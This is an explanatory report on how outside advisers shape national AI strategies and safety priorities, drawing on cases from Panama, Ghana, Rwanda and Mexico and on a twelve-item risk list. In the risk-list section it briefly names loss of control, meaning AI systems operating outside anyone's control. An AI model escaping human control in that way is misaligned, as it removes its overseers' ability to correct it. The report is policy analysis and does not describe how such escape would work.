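# How management consultancies and other outside advisers shape national AI safety priorities

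## Who advises governments on AI, and what they are asked to do

Panama announced a ten-year National Artificial Intelligence Strategy in July 2026. The US university Georgia Tech (2026) says two of its employees wrote it with the country's science secretariat, and the chipmaker AMD also took part.

Other governments also pay or invite outside advisers, meaning people or organisations with no permanent place in government, to help write AI policy, test AI models and fill posts. These advisers include management consultancies, think tanks, development agencies and staff on loan. They bring capacity (the staff, skills, money and time a government needs to make policy and check the advice it receives). Many also bring a template (a framework or checklist they apply in several countries). The question is whether governments that take this help consider fewer AI risks than they otherwise would,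 and whether the gain in capacity makes up for any loss.

### Strategies and safety institutes

A national AI strategy is a government document that sets out a country's aims for AI, the measures to achieve them, the bodies responsible and sometimes a budget. Canada published the first in 2017, and more than 30 other countries and regions had followed by December 2020 (Zhang, Mishra and colleagues, *The AI Index 2021 Report*, 2021). Canada's latest strategy, from June 2026, covers ten years and concentrates on public trust and national control of technology (Aldane, *Canada publishes new national AI strategy with focus on trust and sovereignty*, 2026). Risk is usually one of several subjects in these strategies. Panama's, for example, has five pillars: governance and regulation; talent and institutions; data and infrastructure; ethics, inclusion and sustainability; and international cooperation.

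An AI safety institute is a public body that tests advanced AI models and studies their risks. The UK announced one in 2023. *U.K. drops AI safety focus and signs up Anthropic* (Meyer, 2025) reports that it focused mainly on the use of AI to help develop chemical or biological weapons and on the loss of human control over AI, with misinformation and bias as a secondary concern. The government renamed it the AI Security Institute in February 2025. Outsiders can help write a strategy or work for an institute, which may buy tests from contractors or borrow staff.

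### The steps of strategy-making

A national AI strategy usually passes through seven steps: mandate, diagnosis, benchmarking, consultation, drafting, cabinet approval and delivery. Governments overlap or reorder these steps freely. Templates for the process date back at least to the World Economic Forum's *A Framework for Developing a National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2019), which included objectives, "key dimensions" and an implementation plan. The World Bank's more detailed *Devising a Strategic Approach to Artificial Intelligence* (Bjurman Bergman and Appaya, 2025) divides the work into seven modules, from "Get Set Up" to "Adopt, Launch, and Adjust".

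The mandate is the decision to have a strategy and to make someone responsible for it. Only a government can make that decision, but outside material may shape it before any adviser arrives. Bjurman Bergman and Appaya supply sample terms of reference for the task force and priorities for its first meeting. They invite policy makers to decide what kind of approach suits them, and do not presume that every country needs a strategy.

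Outsiders often enter at the diagnosis stage, which takes stock of what a country has and lacks. In Panama, the Georgia Tech team began with an "Evaluation of the Artificial Intelligence Ecosystem" and presented its conclusions in September 2025, according to Newsroom Panama's *Panama's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy Advances*. In Guatemala, the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) did the assessment. It rated the country "basic" on regulation and ethics and "opportunistic" on its AI ecosystem and on government use of AI, according to the Joint SDG Fund, a UN financing body. It also found that Guatemala had no formal national strategy and no structured funding. Such an assessment can find gaps only in the areas it covers, so whoever designs it has some influence over every later step.

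Benchmarking compares a country with others. Officials can use published indexes, which Bjurman Bergman and Appaya recommend as a high-level overview, or comparisons from consulting firms such as the Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a US management consultancy. BCG's *Execution, Not Ambition, Now Separates AI Economies* (2026) adds Japan and South Korea to its class of "pioneers".

Consultation can come before or after drafting. Before finishing the text for Panama, Georgia Tech's team held workshops and interviews and drew on a survey, open to any resident, that more than 6,700 Panamanians answered. In Cyprus, a national AI taskforce drafted the strategy first, and the deputy ministry for research then opened it to public comment until 31 August 2026, according to the Cyprus News Agency's *Αρχίζει δημόσια διαβούλευση για Εθνική Στρατηγική για την Τεχνητή Νοημοσύνη* (2026). The order matters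 a little, because people who answer a survey can raise new subjects, while people who comment on a finished draft mostly react to the subjects already in it. In both cases somebody has to decide which answers reach the final text, and in Panama outsiders wrote that text.

Ministers decide what cabinet approves. An adviser may prepare the papers and brief the people in the room but has no vote, and ministers can remove or add anything.

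Delivery is the longest step. Algeria set up five thematic committees to carry out its strategy, including one for large language models, the technology behind chatbots (Whitehead, 2026, *Algeria Creates Five Committees to Implement AI Strategy*). Rwanda's cabinet approved a national AI agency in June 2026, and the president appointed three of its senior officials in October (allAfrica, 2026, *Rwanda: National Ai Agency Gets New Leaders*). The new chief operations officer had spent five years at Smart Africa, an alliance of African states that promotes digital technology, and then ran the Rwanda AI Scaling Hub. Careers like this make it harder to distinguish advisers from officials. Outsiders also work on delivery directly, under contracts to run programmes, train staff or track results.

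### Kinds of outside adviser

Four kinds of adviser recur, and they differ in who pays them, what they hand over and whom they answer to.

| Adviser | Who pays | What they hand over | Whom they answer to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consulting firm | The client government, or a donor on its behalf | Benchmarks, draft strategies, delivery plans, test results | The client, within the contract, and the firm's own partners |
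| Think tank | Foundations, companies, governments, private donors | Research, briefings, proposed wording | Its board and, less directly, its funders |
| Development agency or UN body | Donor or member governments | Assessments, handbooks, training, project consultants | Its governing body, and the host government by agreement |
| Seconded staff | The home organisation or an outside funder, in whole or part | Working time inside a ministry or institute | An official day to day, and the home organisation for pay and career |

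These differences also affect what outsiders can later find out. A consulting contract should leave a record of the price and the deliverable. Think tanks publish their papers, but it is much harder to see how officials use them. A person on secondment (a temporary posting inside government while another organisation employs or pays them) may draft a page that the ministry issues under its name alone.

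Different kinds of adviser also work together. BCG and JICA's *Playbook for National AI Strategy and Implementation* (2026) is a joint template from a consulting firm and Japan's development agency. The World Bank handbook has two staff authors, but three consultants contributed substantially and a donor-backed programme supported it. One of those consultants, Jane Munga, is also listed as a senior adviser to the main international scientific report on AI risk, with the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, as her affiliation. The pool of people who do this work may be fairly small.

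Panama's advisers fit none of the four rows neatly. Georgia Tech is a university with a unit that develops AI solutions, and AMD sells the chips on which AI runs. AMD has an obvious interest in a country that is about to build AI infrastructure, though nothing in Georgia Tech's account indicates that the company changed the text. Consulting firms have commercial interests too. BCG argues that governments, not the private sector, should set AI standards and priorities, and it makes this argument while presenting ASPIRE, a framework it developed while helping governments with their strategies.

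### The risk list

Judging whether advice narrows a government's view of AI risks requires a fixed list of risks to check documents against. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) is the best available starting point. It drew on more than 100 experts, including an advisory panel with nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. The report covers general-purpose AI, meaning systems that can do many kinds of task, and sorts the risks under eight headings.

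Bengio and colleagues deliberately limited the 2026 edition to "emerging risks" at the frontier of AI capabilities, and they note that the previous edition also covered bias, environmental impacts, privacy and copyright. Market concentration also no longer has its own heading. The risk list therefore adds four items from the earlier *International AI Safety Report* (2025) to those eight, for a total of twelve.

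| Risk | What it means | Edition | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI-generated content and crime | Scams, fraud, blackmail and non-consensual sexual imagery | 2026 | |
| Influence and manipulation | AI-generated material that changes people's beliefs for someone else's ends | 2026 | |
| Cyberattacks | AI that finds software flaws and writes malicious code for attackers | 2026 | Yes, if large |
| Biological and chemical weapons | AI that gives would-be attackers expert help with such weapons | 2026 | Yes |
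| Reliability failures | Invented facts, faulty code, bad advice, and errors by AI agents that act before a human can step in | 2026 | |
| Loss of control | AI systems that operate outside anyone's control, with no clear way to regain it | 2026 | Yes |
| Labour market impacts | Automation of mental work that costs jobs or lowers wages | 2026 | |
| Human autonomy | Reliance on AI that weakens critical thinking or independent choice | 2026 | |
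| Bias | Outputs that disadvantage people by race, gender, age, disability or opinion | 2025 | |
| Privacy | Leaks of personal data, and AI that infers sensitive facts about people | 2025 | |
| Market concentration | Dependence on a few suppliers, so that one fault can hit many critical sectors at once | 2025 | |
| Environmental harm | The energy, water and raw materials that AI computing consumes | 2025 | |

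"Severe" refers to the possible scale of harm, which could reach mass casualties or worse, not to its likelihood. The evidence for the twelve items also varies. Bengio and colleagues consider it robust for AI-generated media and cybersecurity, while for risks that depend on future capabilities it comes from modelling, laboratory studies and theory. An adviser who leaves out loss of control may simply be applying a stricter standard of proof.

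The list omits two headings from the 2025 edition. It omits copyright because that is largely a dispute between rights holders and AI companies, and courts are already dealing with it. It omits the global divide in AI research because that is closely related to the divide in access to AI, which Bjurman Bergman and Appaya give as a reason to have a strategic approach at all. Most strategies exist to address that problem, so including it would do little to distinguish them.

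The list has its own biases. Neither edition has a heading for state surveillance or autonomous weapons. Because both editions deal with general-purpose AI, they give less attention to the single-purpose systems, such as credit scoring, that some governments encounter first. Outside advisers also contributed to the 2026 edition. The consultancy Deloitte, the think tank RAND and several AI developers reviewed drafts, and staff of the UK institute served in the secretariat.

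### Two meanings of "AI safety"

Some governments use "AI safety" to mean fairness and reliability, while others use it mainly for severe risks. In the Bletchley Declaration, which followed the first international AI Safety Summit in 2023, governments placed "particular safety risks" at the frontier of AI and mentioned misuse, control and cybersecurity. They also recognised human rights, fairness, accountability and privacy, but as broader impacts. By contrast, India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, writes in a foreword to the 2026 report that for India and the Global South AI safety is "closely tied to inclusion, safety and institutional readiness".

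The UK institute initially covered both security and AI's effects on society. When the government renamed it, ministers said it would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, said its focus had been on security from the start, but Meyer pointed out that it had invited grant applications on AI's effects on society. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent research body in London, objected that harms from bias, discrimination and privacy violations were well established and might now go unaddressed. Meyer also inferred from the announcement that the institute was moving away from work on loss of control, but this looks doubtful because the institute later supplied staff to a report with a full section on the subject.

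Much of the dispute over outside advisers is about what "safety" means. Suppose a consultancy drafts a strategy that covers bias, privacy and job losses but omits all three severe risks. Someone who takes safety to mean severe risks will call the draft dangerously narrow, while someone who takes it to mean fairness will think the draft covers the right topics and that the real narrowing was what the UK did in 2025. Checking a strategy against all twelve items avoids having to choose between these definitions, but it gives environmental harm the same weight as biological weapons, so the severe risks need a separate count.

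Meyer linked the UK's change to the government's wish to stay aligned with the Trump administration and did not mention any adviser. Governments can narrow their own agendas for political reasons, so a strategy that covers few risks is weak evidence that the advisers who helped write it narrowed its scope.

### Naming a risk and acting on it

A government can name a risk in a strategy, such as AI helping someone make a biological weapon, without committing anyone to act on it. Acting on that risk would take money to test models, people trained to run the tests and interpret the results, and perhaps a law that obliges developers to cooperate. A government can have some of these without the others. In *Who Can Change Course?*, a review of 72 works on national control of AI, Tran (2026) observes that regulators may hold strong legal powers but have too few qualified staff to use them. Tran also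 argues that strategies make some risks more visible than others, so their wording matters, but that ethical language in a strategy does not prove that the people affected can influence decisions. Tran chose the 72 works by judgement, and the review does not measure how often either problem occurs.

New institutions are better evidence of action than new wording, but what they work on still needs checking. Rwanda's agency, for example, has a mandate to coordinate the development and adoption of AI, and it could be well staffed without anyone working on cyberattacks.

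A country may also deal with a risk that its AI strategy never mentions, because an intelligence service, a health ministry or a separate institute is already responsible for it. Comparing strategies with the risk list can therefore show that a document omits a risk, but a researcher would need to check budgets, staffing and statutes to establish that the government neglects it.

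## Why hired advice might narrow or widen the risks a government considers

Researchers were debating governments' use of hired advisers long before any country had an AI strategy. Most of their work is about management consultants, and very little is about AI. It gives reasons to expect that hired advice could either narrow or widen the risks a government considers, but it cannot show that either has happened in AI policy.

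### Consultocracy and *The Big Con*

The word "consultocracy" goes back to Hood and Jackson (1991), who described "elite and influential networks of consultants" that dominate public institutions from within. Ylönen and Kuusela (2018), in *Consultocracy and its discontents*, use it more broadly, for a state in which short-term, bought-in expertise increasingly replaces the long-term work of civil servants and even politicians. They examined the payment records of Finnish ministries and interviewed 52 consultants, officials, politicians and others. Because they were looking for problems and set aside some interviewees' favourable views, their study shows how dependence on consultants can arise, but not how common it is.

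Consultants' influence on government has varied by country. Saint-Martin (1998), in *The New Managerialism and the Policy Influence of Consultants in Government*, compared Britain, Canada and France during the New Public Management reforms, which brought business methods into government from the 1980s. Consultants had the most influence in Britain, somewhat less in Canada and the least in France. Saint-Martin attributes this to British and Canadian consultancy having grown early out of accountancy, with firms that had worked inside government for about 30 years, while French consultants arrived only in the 1980s.

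*Management Consultants, the State, and the Politics of Administrative Reform* (1998) contains the best reply to the fear that consultants make all governments alike. Saint-Martin found that Britain and Canada both relied more on consultants but did not converge on the same reforms. The reforms differed because consultants had more access to decision-makers in one country than in the other.

Mazzucato and Collington, in *The Big Con* (2023), worry more about what happens to the government that hires consultants. Radanović (2024), in *Book Review*, identifies their central question as what happens to an organisation that stops learning by doing because someone else does the work. In *Consultants and the crisis of capitalism*, their summary of the book for Social Europe, Mazzucato and Collington point to France's Covid-19 vaccination drive, in which consultancies were deeply involved. By early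 January 2021 France had given about 5,000 doses, against 316,000 in Germany and 139,000 in Spain. They cite a French researcher's view that the consultancies tended to import operating models from other industries. The dose counts do not separate the consultants' effect from that of decisions French ministers made themselves.

Morris (2023), in *Review*, considers Mazzucato and Collington's book eloquent but deliberately polemical. In Morris's view, the evidence is selected to advance the argument, and much of it comes from the UK and the US. Morris would like to read more about cases where consultants left a government more capable than they found it. Mazzucato and Collington accept outside advisers who work openly and "from the sidelines", but object to those who run the programme.

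### Copying without consultants

National strategies might look alike even if no government had hired an adviser. DiMaggio and Powell (2000), in *The iron cage revisited*, first published in 1983, describe three processes that make organisations in the same field similar: coercive (pressure from bodies on which an organisation depends), normative (shared training and professional standards) and mimetic (imitation). Powell (2023), in *The Iron Cage Revisited*, expects imitation where success is ambiguous or hard to predict. AI safety policy fits that description because a country that has suffered no AI disaster cannot easily tell whether this is due to its policy or to luck.

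Consultants can speed up the process by which organizations copy each other. DiMaggio and Powell compare them to Johnny Appleseed, the American folk hero who planted apple trees wherever he went, because they spread "a few organizational models throughout the land". In *Unlocking the “Iron Cage” of Corporate Conformity*, Harrison (2024) recounts one of the cases behind the idea, in which WNET, a public television station in New York, brought in consultants when it faced deep budget cuts. The station had many small, autonomous departments, and the consultants recommended a more top-down structure that made it look like any other broadcaster.

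But *Institutional Isomorphism Revisited* (Beckert, 2010) argues that the same processes can also push organisations apart. Early in the twentieth century, German lawmakers opposed an estate tax on the British model because they thought it culturally alien, regardless of its economic effects. Competition can also make countries diverge when one looks for a niche its rivals have left open. Powell accepts part of this criticism and lists "(unintended) diversity" among the possible results of copying.

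Political scientists call the movement of policies between states "policy transfer". According to Benson and Jordan (2011), Dolowitz and Marsh coined the term in 1996 to cover both voluntary borrowing and cases where one government or international body pushes another to adopt a policy. Stone (2003) distinguishes successful transfer from transfer that is uninformed, incomplete or inappropriate. Transfer would be incomplete, for example, if a government copied another country's paragraph on AI testing but not the laboratory or legal powers needed to carry it out.

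Stone (2012), in *Transfer and translation of policy*, considers it unusual for a policy to be copied directly. Intermediaries change it on the way, and local institutions keep changing it after it arrives. Stone also concludes that knowledge spreads further than policy. An adviser might therefore teach officials about a risk that never appears in the national AI strategy, and a researcher who read only the strategy would miss that influence.

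### Governments choose their advisers

All these arguments are open to the same objection, that governments pick the adviser, write the brief, and may already know what answer they want. Ylönen and Kuusela acknowledge that a commission can range from a "blank check" for the consultant to a result closely aligned with the client's interests.

Outside advice can also help decision-makers deflect criticism. Beckert observes that a decision-maker who copies a respected model has some protection if it fails, because others would have done the same. In the early 1990s, Eastern European politicians presented their new institutions as imitations of admired foreign ones, partly to allay suspicion that they had designed them to benefit their own side. Travelwest's *Policy transfer and learning in the field of transport* describes governments that looked for foreign lessons with a preferred answer already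 in mind.

If a minister has already decided to leave loss of control out of an AI strategy, an adviser who also leaves it out hasn't narrowed the range of risks considered, because the strategy would have omitted it anyway. The adviser may still do some harm, since a parliament may find it harder to reopen a decision that has an expert's name on it.

The objection is weaker in two situations. The first is when the government knows too little to write a good brief, since a ministry cannot ask for a chapter on a risk that none of its staff has heard of. Morris makes the related point that clients without in-house expertise cannot judge the quality of what they buy. The second is when the choice has become a habit. Finland's Ministry of Finance paid one salary consultancy €140,000 in one year without a tender, by splitting the project into contracts below the €30,000 threshold. Finnish law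 prohibits this practice, but Ylönen and Kuusela found it in every ministry whose detailed accounts they examined.

Governments may also choose an adviser because others did. *Modes of Interorganizational Imitation* examined how firms chose investment banks to advise them on 539 acquisitions between 1988 and 1993. Uncertainty made firms more likely to copy common choices, but not more likely to copy those that had turned out well. If ministries behave like those firms, one adviser's template could spread on reputation alone.

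### How advice could narrow the list

Reusing a framework can narrow the risks a government considers. Suppose a firm writes a checklist of AI risks for its first government client. Most of the cost lies in that first job, so the firm has good reason to use the checklist again. In the next country, the same headings structure the diagnosis, the workshops and then the draft strategy. If the checklist has no heading for biological weapons, nobody collects material on them, and anyone who wants them in the strategy must argue for a new chapter late in the process with no material to support it.

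The Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives, a think tank critical of outsourcing, complains that consultants sell standardised reports to different municipalities with no regard for local context, but it does not count how often this happens. Stone cites research on "policy plagiarism", in which overstretched policymakers cut and paste from foreign models. Reusing a template narrows a strategy only if the template omits a risk that officials would otherwise have included. Whether it does depends on what the template contains and how good the officials are.

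**Commercial interest in AI adoption.** Consulting firms charge for their staff's time, and Morris identifies repeat work as their central incentive. Many also sell help with adopting AI. Deloitte, for example, has dedicated units that advise governments on using AI in public services, according to the Canadian Centre for Policy Alternatives. A strategy that favours rapid adoption creates more of this work, so an adviser that sells it has some reason to play down risks that might slow adoption.

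Commercial incentives can also widen the range of risks a government considers. A firm that sells solutions benefits when a client discovers new problems, and Ylönen and Kuusela cite research that makes this complaint about consultants. Commercial interest may therefore have more effect on which risks a government considers than on how many. Firms can sell audits and compliance work to address bias, privacy and cybersecurity. But the remedy for loss of control may be to delay a system or not to build it, and a firm that sells deployment earns nothing from a delay.

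**Benchmarking can favour what is easy to count.** If an adviser measures AI graduates, computing capacity and private investment, and the client scores badly, ministers may ask how to improve the score and set targets for those indicators. Loss of control over AI has no obvious national indicator, so it neither lowers the score nor attracts a target. One Finnish consultant told Ylönen and Kuusela that whatever "can be converted into euros should be converted into euros", so that decisions about values could come afterwards. That is reasonable for a decision about office space, but with severe risks, ministers may see the converted items first and never reach the rest. An index that scored countries on their ability to test AI models would widen the risks ministers consider, so the problem is the choice of indicators, not benchmarking itself.

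**Loss of in-house skill** takes the longest to develop. Officials hand over a task and stop practising it. The people who knew how to do it leave, and their successors cannot check the next adviser's work, so they rely on that adviser more. When a new director joined Finland's Ministry of Finance, long after the previous one had left, a contracted consultant had "the best overall picture of things". The dependence lasted for years, until the director had learned the job and found that the consultant no longer knew anything the director did not. This suggests that a determined official can reverse the loss.

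Officials who have never tested an AI model may not notice that a contractor's tests skipped a dangerous capability. Tran raises this problem when asking whether a ministry can evaluate an AI system independently of its supplier. The argument applies less directly to a government without AI specialists, which has no skill to lose but may miss a chance to build some.

### How advice could widen it

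Advisers who have worked in several countries know what went wrong there. Stone includes consultants and visiting experts among the people who carry overseas experience, and notes that governments can combine lessons from several countries. Governments can also learn which policies to avoid. An official who has only seen AI used to sort tax returns might learn from an adviser about a foreign benefits system that wrongly cut people off.

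Technical expertise matters most for severe risks. Deciding whether a model could help someone make a chemical weapon takes knowledge of both chemistry and AI, and many ministries have neither. Networks of experts can fill such gaps, but Stone's survey of the research shows that this also gives them considerable control over what decision-makers learn. A government advised only by cybersecurity specialists will probably hear a lot about cyberattacks and less about jobs.

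Outsiders may also be freer to raise subjects that officials avoid. A civil servant who warns that the minister's favourite project will lead to job losses may miss the next promotion. Tran lists protection for serious challenge as one of five conditions for an institution to learn. A think tank with its own funding has some of that protection, and much more than a consulting firm that hopes for another contract.

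Finland is a mixed example. Sitra, a government-owned fund and think tank, commissioned a report that called for "revolutionary development paths" and treated the Finnish welfare society as a rigidity to overcome. Few civil servants could have written that in a ministry paper. But Sitra's researchers wanted public funding to go to people who question established ideas, so the outside writer was blunt in a way the client liked.

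### A worked example

Whether a template narrows or widens the range of risks considered depends partly on whether one looks at a single country or several. Suppose there are ten risks, numbered 1 to 10 and unrelated to the twelve-item risk list. Officials in country A, working alone, would cover risks 1, 2 and 3. An adviser's template covers risks 2 to 7. If the template replaces the officials' draft, the strategy gains risks 4 to 7 and loses risk 1. If the officials add the template to their draft, the strategy covers risks 1 to 7.

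Replacement increases the number of risks in country A's strategy from three to six, so by a simple count it widens the strategy. But that count treats all risks as equally important. If risk 1 were loss of control and the four new risks were all minor, a reasonable person might prefer the officials' version.

Now add four more countries, each of which would also cover three risks on its own.

| Country | Officials alone | Template replaces the draft | Template added to the draft |
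|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1, 2, 3 | 2–7 | 1–7 |
| B | 4, 5, 8 | 2–7 | 2–8 |
| C | 6, 7, 9 | 2–7 | 2–7, 9 |
| D | 1, 2, 4 | 2–7 | 1–7 |
| E | 3, 6, 8 | 2–7 | 2–8 |
| All five together | 1–9 (nine risks) | 2–7 (six risks) | 1–9 (nine risks) |

When all five governments replace their drafts with the same list of six risks, each country covers six risks instead of three, but the group as a whole covers six instead of nine. No country covers risks 1, 8 or 9 any longer. No single government has much reason to object, because its own strategy has improved. But countries also learn from one another, and only country C was working on risk 9, so once C drops it, the other four have nobody to learn about it from.

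Adding the template to the existing draft avoids the loss but makes more work for officials, who have to defend their own items against a finished document. Replacing the draft does the most harm in governments with strong officials, because they would have covered more risks on their own. Officials who would have covered eight risks, for example, lose two by switching to a template of six. Strong officials are also the best placed to refuse the replacement.

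### What each view predicts

When a national strategy has a gap, the adviser may have caused it, the government may have wanted it, or the country may have copied it from other countries. Each explanation leads to different expectations.

| What to check | If advisers shape the content | If governments shape it | If countries copy one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar texts | One adviser's clients resemble each other more than they resemble comparable countries | Texts resemble each other where governments share aims, whoever advised them | Texts resemble those of admired countries, with or without an adviser |
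| Omissions | Gaps match the template, even where officials or the public had raised the risk | Gaps match what ministers left out of the brief | Gaps match those in admired countries' strategies |
| A change of adviser | The risks covered change although the government stays the same | The risks covered change with new ministers, not with new advisers | The risks covered change after leading countries revise their strategies |
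| Few officials | The adviser has a stronger effect | It makes little difference, because ministers still set the brief | Officials copy more, because they are less certain |

Similarity between texts is the weakest of the four tests, because governments with the same aims may hire the same adviser. A change of adviser within one country is more informative, unless the government switched because it had already changed its mind. Comparing countries by their number of officials cannot separate an adviser's influence from ordinary copying, since both should be stronger where officials are few. A stronger influence there could also lengthen the list of risks, as in the example. Saint-Martin's work suggests also checking the adviser's access to ministers, which may matter more than the size of the civil service.

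If Mazzucato and Collington are right about lost skills, any narrowing should grow with time, and a government's second or third strategy should follow its adviser's template more closely than the first. If advice mainly widens the risks a government considers, an adviser's clients should cover more risks than similar countries without one, especially technical risks that generalist officials would struggle to assess. The most direct test would compare the final text with a draft that officials wrote before the adviser arrived, to see which risks the officials had included, which the adviser added, and which disappeared.

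## Public records of who wrote national AI strategies

Governments rarely publish what their officials had drafted before an adviser arrived, so the most direct test of whether advisers narrowed a strategy is usually impossible. Governments and advisers do publish acknowledgement pages, project descriptions and, in Ghana's case, two versions of the same strategy. These sources prove that outsiders took part in several national AI strategies, but they are much weaker evidence of which parts the outsiders wrote.

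### Eight documented cases

In the table, "good" proof means the government or an independent source names the adviser and describes a specific task. "Fair" means the adviser's involvement is certain, but the task is vague or only the adviser describes it. "Weak" means the adviser is the only source.

| Country and year | Outside adviser | Who paid | What the adviser did | Proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
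| Mexico, 2018 | Oxford Insights and C Minds | UK government | Interviewed experts and wrote a report with recommendations; the government wrote its own strategy | Good |
| Rwanda, 2023 | The Future Society, with GIZ and a World Economic Forum centre | Probably Germany, through GIZ | Helped develop the policy; share of the drafting unknown | Fair |
| Ghana, 2023 version | The Future Society, with GIZ and Smart Africa | Probably Germany, through GIZ | Facilitated a process of interviews and workshops; share of the drafting unknown | Fair |
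| Ghana, 2025 version | The same three, plus the UK foreign ministry, UNESCO and two Ghanaian AI labs | Germany, the UK and Smart Africa helped | Policy analysis, facilitation and ethics advice | Fair |
| Egypt, 2024 | JICA | Probably Japan | Helped choose pilot projects, five years after the strategy | Weak |
| Vietnam, 2024 | JICA | Probably Japan | Advised on a plan to train AI specialists, three years after the strategy | Weak |
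| India (Telangana state), by 2026 | JICA | Unclear | Helped develop a state data exchange | Weak |
| Panama, 2026 | Georgia Tech | Unclear | Wrote the strategy with the science secretariat | Fair |

Panama is the only country where an adviser states outright that its people wrote the strategy. In Rwanda and Ghana, the credits use words such as "support" and "facilitation", which could mean anything from logistical help to drafting the whole document. JICA, Japan's aid agency, does not claim to have written a strategy for any of its three countries.

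### Ghana, where both versions survive

Ghana's first AI strategy, the Ministry of Communications and Digitalisation's *Ghana National AI Strategy* (2023), covers 2023 to 2033. The ministry names The Future Society, a think tank that works on AI governance, as its "knowledge partner" and lists five of the people who led its work. Germany's development agency, GIZ, supported the project through FAIR Forward, an AI programme of the German development ministry. The team held about 40 expert interviews and four workshops between March and October 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

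John Mahama replaced Nana Akufo-Addo as Ghana's president in January 2025, and a new minister, Samuel Nartey George, took over the strategy. *Ghana Advances National AI Strategy with Multi-Stakeholder Consultation*, from KNUST, a university that took part, describes a meeting at which GIZ's technical adviser said the old draft urgently needed updating because the field had moved so fast. The result was the Ministry of Communication, Digital Technology and Innovations' *Republic of Ghana National Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2025), which Mahama launched in April 2026.

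The new government kept the eight pillars and most of the text around them. The heading on the vision page is now "Ghana 2035", but the next sentence still begins "By 2033".

The risk section is also almost word for word the same. It covers manipulation, job losses, bias and privacy, and briefly mentions deepfakes and inaccurate outputs. It treats cybersecurity as a weakness of services that depend on AI, not as a risk of AI helping attackers. It omits biological and chemical weapons, loss of control, human autonomy, market concentration and environmental harm. The main addition is a paragraph about a UNESCO assessment of how ready Ghana is to develop and use AI ethically.

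The government changed the recommendations far more. Their number rose from 31 to 73, and a few now appear twice. The new ones include a national AI fund starting at 5 billion cedis (roughly $450 million), a ten-thousandfold increase in computing capacity between 2027 and 2035, and GhanaChat, a language model trained on government data and mandatory for every agency. The ministry also upgraded the proposed Responsible AI Office to an Authority. The mission stated in the executive summary is now to harness "AI and AGI", where AGI means artificial general intelligence, or AI that can match people at most intellectual tasks. One recommendation calls for a private Ghanaian AGI lab that competes globally.

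Ghana's government wants its own AGI lab, which gives it an obvious reason to think about loss of control, yet nobody added that risk to the strategy's risk section. This is some evidence that an adviser's framework can outlast the ministers who commissioned it. The reason may simply be inertia, since people who revise a long document tend to add projects and leave the background sections alone. The advisers also never left, so Ghana's case doesn't show whether the framework would survive a change of advisers.

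The unchanged section does not prove that The Future Society narrowed the list either. No earlier draft by Ghanaian officials is public, and without The Future Society they might have written a shorter list or none. The new recommendations also go further on some risks that the old text already named. They would create civil service grades for data protection and cybersecurity officers, turn the Data Protection Commission into an authority with regional offices, and retrain workers who lose their jobs.

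Officials may not have thought of the additions themselves. The final text lists KNUST's Responsible AI Lab and MinoHealth AI Labs, a Ghanaian AI company, as facilitators alongside The Future Society. An AI company could benefit from a national fund and from a rule requiring agencies to use local AI products, although nothing in the text links MinoHealth to those proposals.

The final strategy is also inconsistent about who helped. The executive summary leaves The Future Society, a think tank, out of its list of supporters, but a later page names it as a facilitator and the acknowledgements thank it for "leading policy analysis". Some accounts at the time of the launch left it out altogether. The news site iAfrica listed GIZ, the British foreign ministry, two UN bodies and the KNUST lab as supporters, but not The Future Society, whose risk section Ghana had just adopted for a second time.

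### Rwanda and the travelling office

The Future Society had worked first for Rwanda, whose technology ministry and utilities regulator engaged it in 2020–2021 to produce a national AI policy, ethical guidelines and an implementation strategy, according to the Internet Governance Forum's *AI Commons for Humanity* (2020). GIZ's FAIR Forward programme handled implementation. Rwanda's cabinet approved the policy on 20 April 2023, according to Access Partnership's *Rwandan government approves National AI Policy*.

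Rwanda's *National Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2023) says that the Ministry of ICT and Innovation and the regulator developed it with support from GIZ, The Future Society and the Centre for the Fourth Industrial Revolution, a Rwandan centre linked to the World Economic Forum. The World Economic Forum calls its own centre "a key contributor", while DG Trésor, the French treasury department, describes GIZ as the main partner of Rwanda's AI sector. These accounts may all be true, but they don't show who wrote the text.

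The wording of the strategies is more informative. The OECD's database of AI policies describes Rwanda's proposal for a Responsible AI Office, to be set up in the policy's first year. The office would bring together the organisations carrying out the policy, while "championing the responsible development and deployment of AI". Ghana's 2023 text proposes an office with the same name, the same first-year deadline and almost the same duties. It is unlikely that the two ministries came up with that wording independently.

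The two proposals differed: Rwanda's office would sit inside the ministry, while Ghana's would be independent, with the Data Protection Commission as its temporary home. It is also unclear from the shared wording which adviser carried it from one country to the other, because GIZ worked on both texts. Ghana's officials could have borrowed it from Rwanda themselves. Ghana's ministry says it modelled the office on bodies in Singapore, Egypt and the UK, which suggests ordinary copying between countries as well as the reuse of an adviser's template.

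The ministry notes that several pillars of Ghana's strategy overlap with those in *AI for Africa*, a 2021 blueprint by Smart Africa, GIZ and the firm GFA Consulting. GIZ helped write the continental blueprint and then supported a national strategy that resembled it.

Rwanda's proposed office may have grown into a larger national agency. CapMad's *Rwanda creates National AI Agency to steer its digital strategy* reports that the government presents the new agency as a continuation of the 2023 policy. An outside team may have suggested the original office, but the cabinet decided three years later to give the job to a national agency.

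### Mexico, where the work stopped

In Mexico the advisers' report and the government's strategy were separate documents. The UK's Prosperity Fund paid for the report, which was written by Oxford Insights, a British consultancy, and C Minds, a Mexican company. *Mexico the story and lessons behind Latin America's first AI strategy*, by Zapata and Gomez-Mont, is the most detailed account. Gomez-Mont runs C Minds, so it is partly the firm's description of its own work.

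Accounts of the report agree on who wrote it but differ in small ways. Zapata and Gomez-Mont say that the Mexican and British governments commissioned it together and that it summarised the views of more than 80 experts. García Benítez and Ruvalcaba-Gómez (2021), in *Análisis de las estrategias nacionales de inteligencia artificial en América Latina*, name the British embassy as the client and count more than 60 interviews.

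The president's office launched the strategy in March 2018. Malta Business Weekly, which interviewed a C Minds director, dates the report's publication to June. Officials must have known the report's contents earlier, because one of the strategy's five actions was a public consultation on the report's medium- and long-term recommendations.

The Digital Trade and Data Governance Hub's *Mexico AI Strategy* lists the advisers' proposals, which included an AI steering group, a national research centre, new master's and PhD programmes, an ethics council, and reviews of privacy and competition law. None of the listed proposals deals with a severe risk, which is unsurprising for 2018. The review of competition law is related to market concentration, a risk missing from Ghana's list.

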